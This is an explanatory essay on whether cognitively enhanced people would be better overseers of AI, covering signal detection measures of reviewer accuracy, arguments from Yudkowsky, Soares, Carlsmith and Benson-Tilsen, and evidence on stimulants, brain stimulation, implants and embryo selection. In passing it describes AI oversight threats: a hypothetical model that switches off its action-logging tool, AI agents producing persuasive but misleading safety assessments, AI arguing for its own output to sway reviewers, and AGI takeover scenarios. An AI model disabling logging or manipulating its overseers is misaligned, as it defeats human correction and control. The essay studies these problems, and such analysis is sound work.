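# Would cognitively enhanced people make more trustworthy overseers of AI?

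## What human overseers of AI do and what makes one trustworthy

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) examine what AI systems produce or do, and decide whether to accept it, correct it or stop it. Developers depend on overseers for alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Oversight gets harder as AI systems improve, so some researchers propose cognitive enhancement, an intervention that raises a person's general ability to reason, learn and solve problems above what it would otherwise have been. Whether enhanced people would be more trustworthy overseers depends on what the job demands and which of those demands intelligence helps a person meet.

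### The work

Some overseers judge a model's answers while developers are still training it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what these raters preferred. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this method relies on people evaluating outputs, which becomes a problem once the outputs exceed human understanding. If raters regularly prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, training makes the model more likely to give confident wrong answers, even to questions the raters never saw.

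Other overseers review code and research that AI systems have written, including the code and research that go into the next AI system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The paper adds that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, by Anthropic's own count for August 2026. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The paper points out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

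Overseers also make decisions about whole AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company therefore placed the model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which called for stronger safeguards. Overseers can also halt work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company now wants structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a full argument about the risks, backed by evidence, and someone has to judge whether that argument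 is sound.

All these jobs share a structure, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide, and intervene or leave it alone. The loop can run at very different speeds. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report before it reaches a patient, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in performance over many cases and eventually retrains the model.

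### When the system knows more than the overseer

Checking an AI's work is easy when the overseer could have done the task, or when success is plain from the result, as when a bridge stays up. The difficulty grows with the capability gap, which is how far the system's ability at a task exceeds the overseer's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the resulting dependency trap, in which people most want AI's help where expert human judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to be confident that the AI is reliable there. It also warns that people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

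More information does not necessarily help an overseer judge an AI's work correctly. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into having the relevant cues, noticing them and interpreting them correctly. A reviewer of AI-written code may have every line on the screen and notice an odd one but still be unable to tell whether it is a clever shortcut or a fault, and safety then depends on the reviewer's judgement.

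In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

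Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become the new bottleneck. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read the extra code. If the number of reviewers stayed the same and each became twice as fast, the review would still take them four times as long as before.

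### Four properties of a trustworthy overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what the system does, know enough about the situation, have self-control, and have intentions that fit the role. An employer can supply much of this, for example by installing a stop button that works or keeping shifts short enough for people to stay alert. The overseer has to bring sound judgement and the will to act on it. Judgement and will consist of four properties that a tester can measure separately.

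Accuracy is the ability to tell sound work from flawed work. To measure it, a tester plants known flaws among sound outputs and counts how many flaws the overseer finds and how many sound outputs the overseer rejects.

An impartial overseer applies the same standard no matter who benefits from the verdict. A tester can check this by presenting the same work under different names, or with different consequences for the overseer's own side, and seeing whether the verdict changes. People are rarely impartial when they assess their own employer's products. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI developers cannot credibly evaluate their own systems, for the same structural reasons that companies cannot audit their own accounts.

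An overseer who resists persuasion judges by the evidence, not by how skilfully someone argues. This matters more for AI than for most things people inspect, such as bridges, because a language model can generate arguments for its own output. The natural test is to show overseers a flawed output with and without an eloquent defence.

Ethical reliability means doing what the role requires even when nobody is watching and the overseer would gain by not doing it. It is the hardest of the four qualities to test, because an overseer who suspects a test will also suspect that someone is watching.

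Suppose a reviewer examines a new model before release and finds that it sometimes switches off the tool that records its actions. She recognises this as a serious flaw, as she would in a rival company's model, and she sees through the development team's ingenious explanation. But she signs the release form anyway, because her bonus depends on the launch date and nobody else will read the logs. She would have passed any test of her judgement, yet the model is released just as it would have been if she had missed the flaw.

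### Sensitivity and threshold

The share of correct verdicts is too coarse a measure of an overseer's accuracy. Psychologists take a finer one from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who look for errors and unfairness in AI outputs.

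In signal detection theory, every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Flawed outputs look more suspicious on average, but some sound outputs look worse than some flawed ones. The levels of suspicion for sound and flawed outputs therefore form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the overseer objects.

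Take an overseer who flags 84 of 100 flawed outputs and 16 of 100 sound ones. On a bell curve about 68% of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average, which leaves 16% in each tail. The overseer's threshold must therefore sit one standard deviation below the average flawed output and one above the average sound output, so the two averages are about 2 apart. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general formulas for checking AI-assisted work:

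$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *H* is the share of flawed outputs flagged, *F* is the share of sound outputs flagged, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the average. *d′* is sensitivity, and *c* is the position of the threshold. For this overseer, *z*(0.84) is 0.99 and *z*(0.16) is −0.99, so *d′* is 1.99 and *c* is 0.

Now let the overseer become warier or more relaxed without getting any better at telling good work from bad. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation changes both counts a great deal and leaves sensitivity where it was:

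| Threshold | Flawed outputs flagged, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 100 | Correct verdicts, of 200 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (quick to object) | 98 | 50 | 148 | 2 |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 168 | 2 |
| High (slow to object) | 50 | 2 | 148 | 2 |

The overseers with the low and high thresholds are both right 74% of the time, though the first misses 2 flaws in 100 and the second misses 50. A less discerning overseer who flags 74 flawed outputs and 26 sound ones also scores 74%, with a sensitivity of only 1.3. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes studies of people working with AI for reporting accuracy, which doesn't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require. So if an enhanced group scored better than an ordinary one, we couldn't tell from the score alone whether its members were better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones or had only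 set better thresholds.

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed. The middle threshold catches 8 of them and raises about 160 false alarms. The low one catches nearly all 10 and raises some 500 false alarms, while the high one catches 5 and raises about 20. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. Under that formula, the high threshold is right if the stakes on a flawed output are about 13 times those on a sound one, the middle threshold if they are 99 times, and the low one if they are about 730 times. An organisation can move its overseers' thresholds with an instruction or a bonus, without cleverer staff. Raising sensitivity takes better information, more time, more skill or, possibly, more intelligence.

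The other three properties fit the scheme less neatly. Partiality appears as a threshold that shifts depending on whose side the work favours. Persuasion could affect either sensitivity or the threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that when a language model is the overseer, a display of rigour might make errors harder to see, which lowers sensitivity, or it might invite doubt, which moves the threshold. The theory can't measure dishonesty, because it assumes that overseers report their real verdicts.

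The method also needs an answer key. Langer and colleagues note that, for unfairness, someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. For work beyond human ability, there may be no answer key. Testers can create one by planting flaws, but only for the kinds of flaw they can think of. Small tests are also a problem because an overseer who catches 5 flaws out of 5 has a hit rate of 100% and, by the formula, infinite sensitivity. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a hit to the count and one flaw to the total, which changes the rate to 92%.

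### What an IQ score measures

Intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, is the ability that a wide range of mental tasks have in common. A typical test asks people to define words, find the next shape in a sequence, do mental arithmetic, and repeat strings of digits backwards. People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others, a pattern that the psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904. The total score reflects that shared ability. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 115 is higher than about 84% of the population's scores.

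IQ scores rank people against each other, so someone with a score of 150 does not reason one and a half times as well as someone with 100. Researchers therefore have to measure directly how much more sensitive to flawed AI work a person would be with 15 more points. Test makers also can't calibrate scores much above 160, because only about one person in 30,000 scores higher than that. The more ambitious hopes for enhancement involve scores in that range.

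Thinking dispositions are how people tend to think unprompted, whereas IQ tests measure how well they can think when told to try hard. One disposition is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a quick intuitive answer before giving it, which psychologists measure with short trick problems. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Another is need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought. Both are loosely correlated with higher IQ, but many able people seldom check their first answer.

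Dispositions are relevant to the overseer's job. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked people to judge true and false statements about politics and COVID-19 vaccines. People who scored well on cognitive reflection were better at telling true statements from false ones, as were people who habitually welcomed evidence against their favoured beliefs. The finding is a correlation, and judging short statements is very different from reviewing an AI system's research. The trick problems used to measure cognitive reflection also require some arithmetic, so they partly measure ability.

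Wisdom is further still from what an IQ test measures. Psychologists disagree about its definition, but most accounts include knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and giving proper weight to other people's interests. Each question on an IQ test has one correct answer, and the test doesn't measure whether someone can judge which questions are worth answering. An overseer deciding whether to release an AI system seldom faces a question of that kind, and has to work out what could go wrong, for whom, and whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

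## The case for enhancing people and the two jobs they might do

Advocates of cognitive enhancement have two different jobs in mind for enhanced people. One is to supervise AI systems while companies build more capable ones, as overseers do today. The other is to do research to solve alignment while governments keep companies from building more capable systems. An argument that supports enhancing the researchers may not support enhancing the supervisors.

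### What supervisors and researchers would need

Supervisors have to judge a large volume of AI work in limited time, and any advantage they have over ordinary reviewers has to last. If a more capable model arrives every few months, a fixed gain in human ability closes a smaller share of the gap between people and AI each time.

Researchers working during a halt could spend ten years on one problem, and a few exceptional people might make most of the progress. But they would have to come up with the ideas themselves and judge them correctly without being able to run the decisive experiment safely.

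Some tasks are hard in both jobs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is choosing what to measure. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure proxies such as honesty, and someone has to judge whether good behaviour on the proxy predicts good behaviour where it matters. Another is deciding which lines of research deserve money and staff. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI agents doing such work could produce convincing but disastrously misleading safety assessments, even without trying to deceive anyone. Hiring more reviewers would help little if they all made the same mistakes, so the hope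 is that enhanced people would make fewer of them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on enhanced researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the best-known version of this hope in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Knowing how to do it should feel different from only believing you know, but the alchemists weren't skilled enough to notice the difference. Most sciences survive such errors because experiments eventually expose them, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe a first failure with superintelligence, meaning AI far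 more capable than any person, would kill everyone.

They argue against giving the alignment problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and people would have no way to check its answer. Enhanced people would have the advantage of sharing everyone else's brain architecture, emotions and basic social motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that some very intelligent people are very altruistic, and that people have some chance of telling who is kind.

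Yudkowsky and Soares also expect enhanced people to be better at criticising their own ideas. People "one or two steps" beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for confirming evidence. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would no longer be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields, so when they expected an idea to work, it would. In signal detection terms, they would have much higher sensitivity to flaws in their own ideas.

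The evidence for this second claim is thin. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. But in 1913 Einstein published a version of the theory with the wrong equations, and he defended it for about two years, partly by arguing that equations of the kind he later adopted were unacceptable. He spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory that never worked. His career shows that a genius can find the truth with little help from experiment but can also argue himself out of it. Nobody has observed people one or two steps beyond Einstein, so the claim is an extrapolation.

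Shared motives are easier to believe in, but only partly reassuring. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post proposing that philanthropists fund enhancement, objected that the motives people share include tribalism, and feared "unaligned" enhanced humans as much as unaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection, agreeing that any group trusted to create superintelligence might pursue its own interests or try to seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the candidates are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives.

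### Why the argument needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares add a condition that comes before all of these, which is that governments must shut down the race to superintelligence. They write that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think even people enhanced well past Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They envision many enhanced researchers working for years or decades. They also want other approaches pursued at the same time, though enhancement is the most promising one they know of.

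Yudkowsky and Soares's case therefore gives little support for using enhanced people as supervisors at companies that are still racing. These supervisors would share human motives and might be better at catching their own rationalisations, but they would lack the time and the freedom from competition that Yudkowsky and Soares consider necessary.

A pause in AI development would be hard to arrange because countries would have to agree on it and then carry it out. Michael Dickens, who advocates pausing as soon as possible, concedes this in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), but he thinks a pause would be easier now than after AI has reached human level.

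Tsvi Benson-Tilsen used to work on alignment and now promotes reprogenetics, technology that lets parents influence their future children's genes. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he argues that a halt to AI development is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare for what follows. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He concedes that reprogenetics is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, since the children would still be growing up.

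But he thinks the effort worthwhile even if AGI will probably come early. Suppose that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that enhancement would end the danger in year 40 instead of year 50. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates:

$$0.95^{40} - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.129 - 0.077 \approx 0.05$$

Five percentage points is a large reduction in the risk of extinction. But the same figures imply an 87% chance that AGI arrives before year 40, in which case the enhanced people would come too late. The calculation also assumes that enhancement, once it comes, removes the danger completely. If it had only a one-in-five chance of doing so, the gain would be one percentage point.

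### Carlsmith's "enhanced human labor"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives enhancement a smaller role. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he compares three routes to a safe superintelligence. People could do all the alignment research themselves. They could first build an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the top human experts, and then work with it. Or they could use what he calls "enhanced human labor", which includes whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer).

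Carlsmith prefers using an AI alignment researcher to having people work alone. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the AI researcher, and would then have fast and plentiful help. He considers enhancing people in case neither route works. Developers who hand the work to an AI must first have some success at giving it human-like values, whereas enhanced people might have such values by default and also be better at alignment research than anyone alive today. Carlsmith supports cautious efforts to enhance people, but he thinks it unwise to count on them and worries that they would require too much restraint from AI developers, especially if progress is fast.

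Anyone who favors enhancing people because expert-level AI researchers have failed must also explain why enhanced people would succeed. The reason can't be that they would add more hours of work, because the AI could add far more. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that enhanced people would know when they were wrong, but that is their least supported claim.

Carlsmith's scheme also has room for enhanced supervisors. He points out that an AI can do the research while people still evaluate it and step in when they find a problem. Experiments can test some of the results, and formal methods such as mathematical proof can check others. People can test the remaining conceptual work only by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a weak test. He doubts, for example, that average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI to help them. A physicist could do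 better, partly because of training and partly because of ability. If more able people are also better judges of conceptual alignment research, enhancement would help supervisors most with that research.

### The reversal test

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, makes a more general case. HIA is human intelligence amplification, his term for enhancement, and X-risk is existential risk, here the risk that AGI destroys humanity. He begins with the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to check for bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who says that raising some quantity would be bad must also say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they must explain why the present level is about right.

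Benson-Tilsen applies this to the risk from AI. He argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce that risk, and that it is implausible that the present level of intelligence is the best one for avoiding it. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk, but adds that this isn't really a proof.

The first line is open to doubt, because a much less intelligent humanity might never build AGI and so would face no danger from it. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where Benson-Tilsen collects arguments against his own position, remarks that humans are barely past the minimum intelligence for having technology at all. The commenter meant this as a reason to expect a lot from 20 or 30 more IQ points, but it also suggests that modestly lower intelligence could have put AI out of reach. Someone who believes less intelligence would be safer in this one respect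 can oppose enhancement without any bias towards the present.

The second line is stronger, though changes in both directions could be bad without any coincidence. Laws, schools and regulators have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change either way could disrupt them. Benson-Tilsen offers this reply to his own test in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. It counts more against sudden enhancement than against slow enhancement, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

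The reversal test also treats intelligence as a single quantity. An enhancement that raised IQ but not wisdom would change the balance between them, which Benson-Tilsen compares to a three-year-old gaining an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. The test shifts the burden of proof onto people who are sure that more intelligence would be harmful, but it can't show how large the benefit is or that an enhanced person would be a better overseer.

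### Do good outcomes need more ideas?

Benson-Tilsen's other main argument is that a shortage of ideas holds back good outcomes more than bad ones. Surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next, while anyone with a knife can cut into a patient. Piling up nuclear material until it melts down is easier than getting usable power from it. He argues that an AI that wreaks havoc is likewise much easier to make than one that benefits humanity. If the first serious error is fatal, people also can't learn to make the beneficial kind by trial and error and have to rely on theory. He concludes that more brainpower would favour the good outcomes.

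The conclusion doesn't follow unless something delays the bad outcome. Suppose that a dangerous AGI is 100 ideas away, that a safe one needs those and 100 more, and that researchers find five ideas a year, beginning with the ones that both need. The dangerous AGI arrives in 20 years, and the safe one would take 40. If enhancement doubles the rate, those times fall to 10 and 20 years. The dangerous AGI still comes first, and people have half as long to prevent it.

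Now suppose a halt blocks the first 100 ideas while researchers work on the others, and that they can make progress on safety without a dangerous AGI to study. For the safety ideas to be ready, the halt has to last 20 years at the old rate or 10 at the doubled rate. Enhancement is clearly valuable in this case, because governments are more likely to keep up a halt for 10 years than for 20.

### Whether enhancement would speed up AI more than alignment

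*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists arguments that the balance could be worse than in that example. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them, but some give him pause. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because limiting it to morally good people seems to him impractical and ethically fraught. Yudkowsky and Soares's wish for visibly altruistic candidates is hard to reconcile with open access, and with any method applied to embryos, which show no character. An institution could still choose which enhanced adults to employ, but it would have no control over what the rest did.

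Many of the rest might go into AI. The field offers money and status, and its puzzles appeal to clever people. It already attracts them despite prominent warnings about the danger. AI developers might also hurry to finish before enhanced people could replace or stop them.

AI development also gains more from extra talent than alignment research does. AI developers have many experiments to run and can see what works. They can combine one new training method with many existing designs, so ideas lead to further ideas and many people can work in parallel. Alignment researchers more often discover why an approach can't work, and newcomers have to learn those reasons before they can contribute. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that AI progress eventually shows up in revenue or chip production, while people can assess alignment only with their own fallible judgement.

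Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment depends more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for ways things could go wrong, which are less closely tied to IQ than technical problem-solving is. If half the time an alignment project takes depends on such qualities, and enhancement doesn't improve them, then the project would go only twice as fast even if the other half took no time.

Enhancement could also weaken a halt. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which scale up proven ideas, from speculative research into new ones. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its energy use and heat, but they can't easily find someone working on an original theory with a home computer. Enhancement would speed up this speculative research most.

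In the other direction, tsvibt argues that more intelligent AI developers would understand sooner that they were building something lethal, and would stop. Developers would also find it harder to dismiss the warnings if many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed than today's developers said that AGI must not be built. He grants that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. He also expects a world with millions more geniuses curing diseases to have less reason to gamble on AGI, although in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* he guesses that this effect is not very large. Able people are going into AI today in full knowledge of the warnings, which counts against his optimism about developers. In *New cause area* he says enhancement probably reduces the risk on balance, but he isn't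 sure.

### Whether strategic judgement rises with intelligence

A comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, probably by the computer scientist Wei Dai, raises a different doubt, which is that enhancement would do little for humanity's poor strategic judgement and might create harder problems for it to deal with. The commenter estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Ten years ago the reason could have been that they had never thought about AI, but that no longer explains it. The commenter infers that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If the commenter is Dai, he raises this doubt even though he favours enhancement combined with a pause in AI.

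The figure of 11 million was too high. About one person in 740 scores above 145, which is three standard deviations above the average, and the commenter had applied that share to the whole world. Another commenter objected that test makers set the average of 100 using people in the richest and healthiest countries. The first commenter had used an AI model for the calculation and asked for a new one based on estimates for different regions. It gave 7.5 million, then roughly 6 to 7 million after the average assumed for China was lowered. A cruder calculation with a world average of 90 gave 1 million. The regional averages are uncertain, but the argument depends only on the number being much larger than the few thousand people who work on AI safety.

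Most people at every level of intelligence do something other than work on AI safety, which weakens the inference. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety and that 300 of them score above 145. If 6 million people score in that range, one in 20,000 of them does this work, compared with about one in 3 million of everyone else. The very intelligent would be about 150 times as likely to do it, though almost none of them did. That ratio would still be poor evidence of good judgement, since employers in the field select for ability, and AI companies probably employ even more people from the same range. Some very intelligent people have also considered the danger and concluded that it is small. Still, the commenter is right that raising many people to 145 would not by itself produce many who work on the problem.

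Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking it through but expected to conclude that enhancement was very valuable. He added that the objection makes it more important to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to give enhanced children a healthy intellectual culture.

Strategic judgement also achieves little without influence over other people. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that real-world power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. An enhanced supervisor who correctly decided that a company should stop training a model would still need managers to listen.

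Some funders hope to raise judgement directly. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* invites projects that would increase wisdom and strategic ability as well as cleverness. Benson-Tilsen expects those qualities to be even harder to raise than intelligence, and in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* he instead relies on enhancing enough people that some will have the other qualities by chance. If one person in 100 is wise enough, and wisdom is unrelated to IQ, then 10,000 enhanced people would include about 100 who are wise enough. No test for wisdom compares with an IQ test, so an employer would have to identify those 100 by their past behaviour.

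## How people could be enhanced, by how much and how soon

Enhancements available now give small gains, and those that might give large gains would take decades to produce a working adult. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls an enhancement strong if it adds 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to take someone from average to genius. Nothing a healthy adult could take, wear or have implanted in late 2026 comes near that.

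### Stimulant drugs

Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), d-amphetamine and modafinil strengthen dopamine and noradrenaline signalling in the brain, which is involved in motivation and wakefulness. Doctors already prescribe these drugs for attention and sleep disorders, so they need no further development. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of healthy people who had slept normally. Methylphenidate improved overall performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. The largest gain in any one ability was 0.43 standard deviations, for recall when people took methylphenidate. If methylphenidate's overall gain carried over fully to an IQ test, it would raise a person's score by about 3 points until the dose wore off.

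Most of those studies tested narrow abilities such as memory or attention. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task, in which people choose items of different weights and values to get the most value into a knapsack with a weight limit. Trying items at random works badly, and as the number of items grows there are soon too many combinations for anyone to remember. Forty people each attended four sessions at least a week apart and took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

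The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones after a placebo. They found the best solution about as often as on a placebo, roughly half the time, but the average value they packed fell slightly. Each move of an item in or out of the knapsack achieved less. Bowman and colleagues traced this to a less systematic search, because the first full knapsack people tried was more random on the drugs.

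People who made better-than-average moves on the placebo tended to make worse-than-average moves on each drug, and vice versa. Random error alone would weaken the correlation between people's results on the placebo and on a drug, but wouldn't make it negative. The size of the reversal is uncertain because only 40 people took part, and they took single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Still, employers would presumably choose able people as overseers, and this experiment suggests the drugs would reduce their performance most.

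Later work is consistent with stimulants increasing effort but not ability. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025) had 75 students study four short texts and sit an exam on them the next day. Some took the drug before studying, some before the exam, and some took only placebos. The placebo group averaged 37.8 points out of 72, against 39.4 and 40.9 for the other two, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with groups of about 25, a trial can reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more. The result counts against a large benefit, but the trial could easily have missed a small one like that in the pooled studies.

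*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (December 2025) suggests a possible reason for the pattern. The researchers compared brain scans from a study of 11,875 children, some of whom took stimulants, and then scanned five healthy adults on methylphenidate. The differences appeared in brain networks linked to wakefulness and reward, not in those that direct attention. Among the children, stimulants also seemed to cancel the harm that too little sleep did to grades. An overseer at the end of a night shift might therefore gain more from a stimulant than a rested one would.

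### Brain stimulation

In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current, usually 1 or 2 milliamps, through part of the brain. The current makes nerve cells there slightly more or less likely to fire. Researchers hope this helps people learn, so they often apply the current while people practise a mental task.

*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Those who also received real brain stimulation ended up 0.19 standard deviations better than those who didn't. Their advantage was 0.42 on tasks they had practised. On working-memory tasks they hadn't practised, it was 0.13, which is compatible with no benefit.

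An overseer needs gains that carry over to new tasks, since each new AI system can fail in ways that nobody has practised spotting. The trials don't firmly establish that the gains fail to carry over, because the difference between 0.42 and 0.13 could be due to chance. The trials are also weak evidence for any benefit, since Wang and colleagues rated 40 sets of results for risk of bias and found only one at low risk.

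Some people may benefit from brain stimulation more than the average person does. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 72 people learned mathematics over five days with real or sham stimulation, using a randomly fluctuating current. People whose frontal and parietal brain regions already worked closely together improved more at calculation. The obstacle to enhancing people this way is the small measured benefit, about the same as that of a pill, rather than availability, since companies already sell simple stimulation devices to the public.

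### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records the activity of nerve cells through implanted electrodes, and software turns the signals into commands. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* in November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage that supplies the main evidence for approving a device. Neuralink had by then worked with more than 30 participants. The implant is still experimental and is meant to let people with paralysis control computers.

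Because of that purpose, no gain has been measured in healthy people. Someone who can't move gains a great deal from typing by thought, but a healthy overseer can already use a keyboard. To make a healthy person more intelligent, the implant would have to improve their thinking. Benson-Tilsen argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that nobody knows how to write software that would do this. He thinks it more promising to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the nerve cells learn to use the new connections.

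He estimates that linking parts of one brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect, while the implants of 2024 provided fewer than 10,000. Electrodes at that time also killed more nerve cells than they recorded from, so adding more would do more damage. Linking two people might need perhaps a hundredth as many connections, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at hard conceptual problems. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, likewise see "very significant technical hurdles" to enhancing people through AI, with or without an implant.

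### Embryo selection

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best score for implantation. By January 2026, when Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2*, companies already offered such screening to reduce the risk of disease.

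The expected gain in IQ, compared with choosing an embryo at random, is:

$$\text{gain} = E_n \times 15 \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2}{2}}$$

*R*² is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the score predicts. Its square root is the correlation between score and IQ, so if the score predicts 10% of the variation, the correlation is about 0.32. The formula halves *R*² because embryos from the same parents share much of their DNA, so their scores have only half the variance of scores in the population. Multiplying by 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points. *Eₙ* is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve and the curve's average.

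For ten embryos *Eₙ* is 1.54. With an illustrative 10% for *R*², the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points. The parents can increase it by having more embryos or using a better score:

| Embryos | Gain if the score predicts 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 11 | 24 |

Each extra embryo adds less to the expected gain, and the best of 100 is not much better than the best of 10. With a score that predicts 10% of the variance in IQ, parents would need more than a billion billion embryos to expect a gain of 30 points. Even the largest gain in the table (bottom right), which no couple could achieve today, is smaller than what Benson-Tilsen calls strong.

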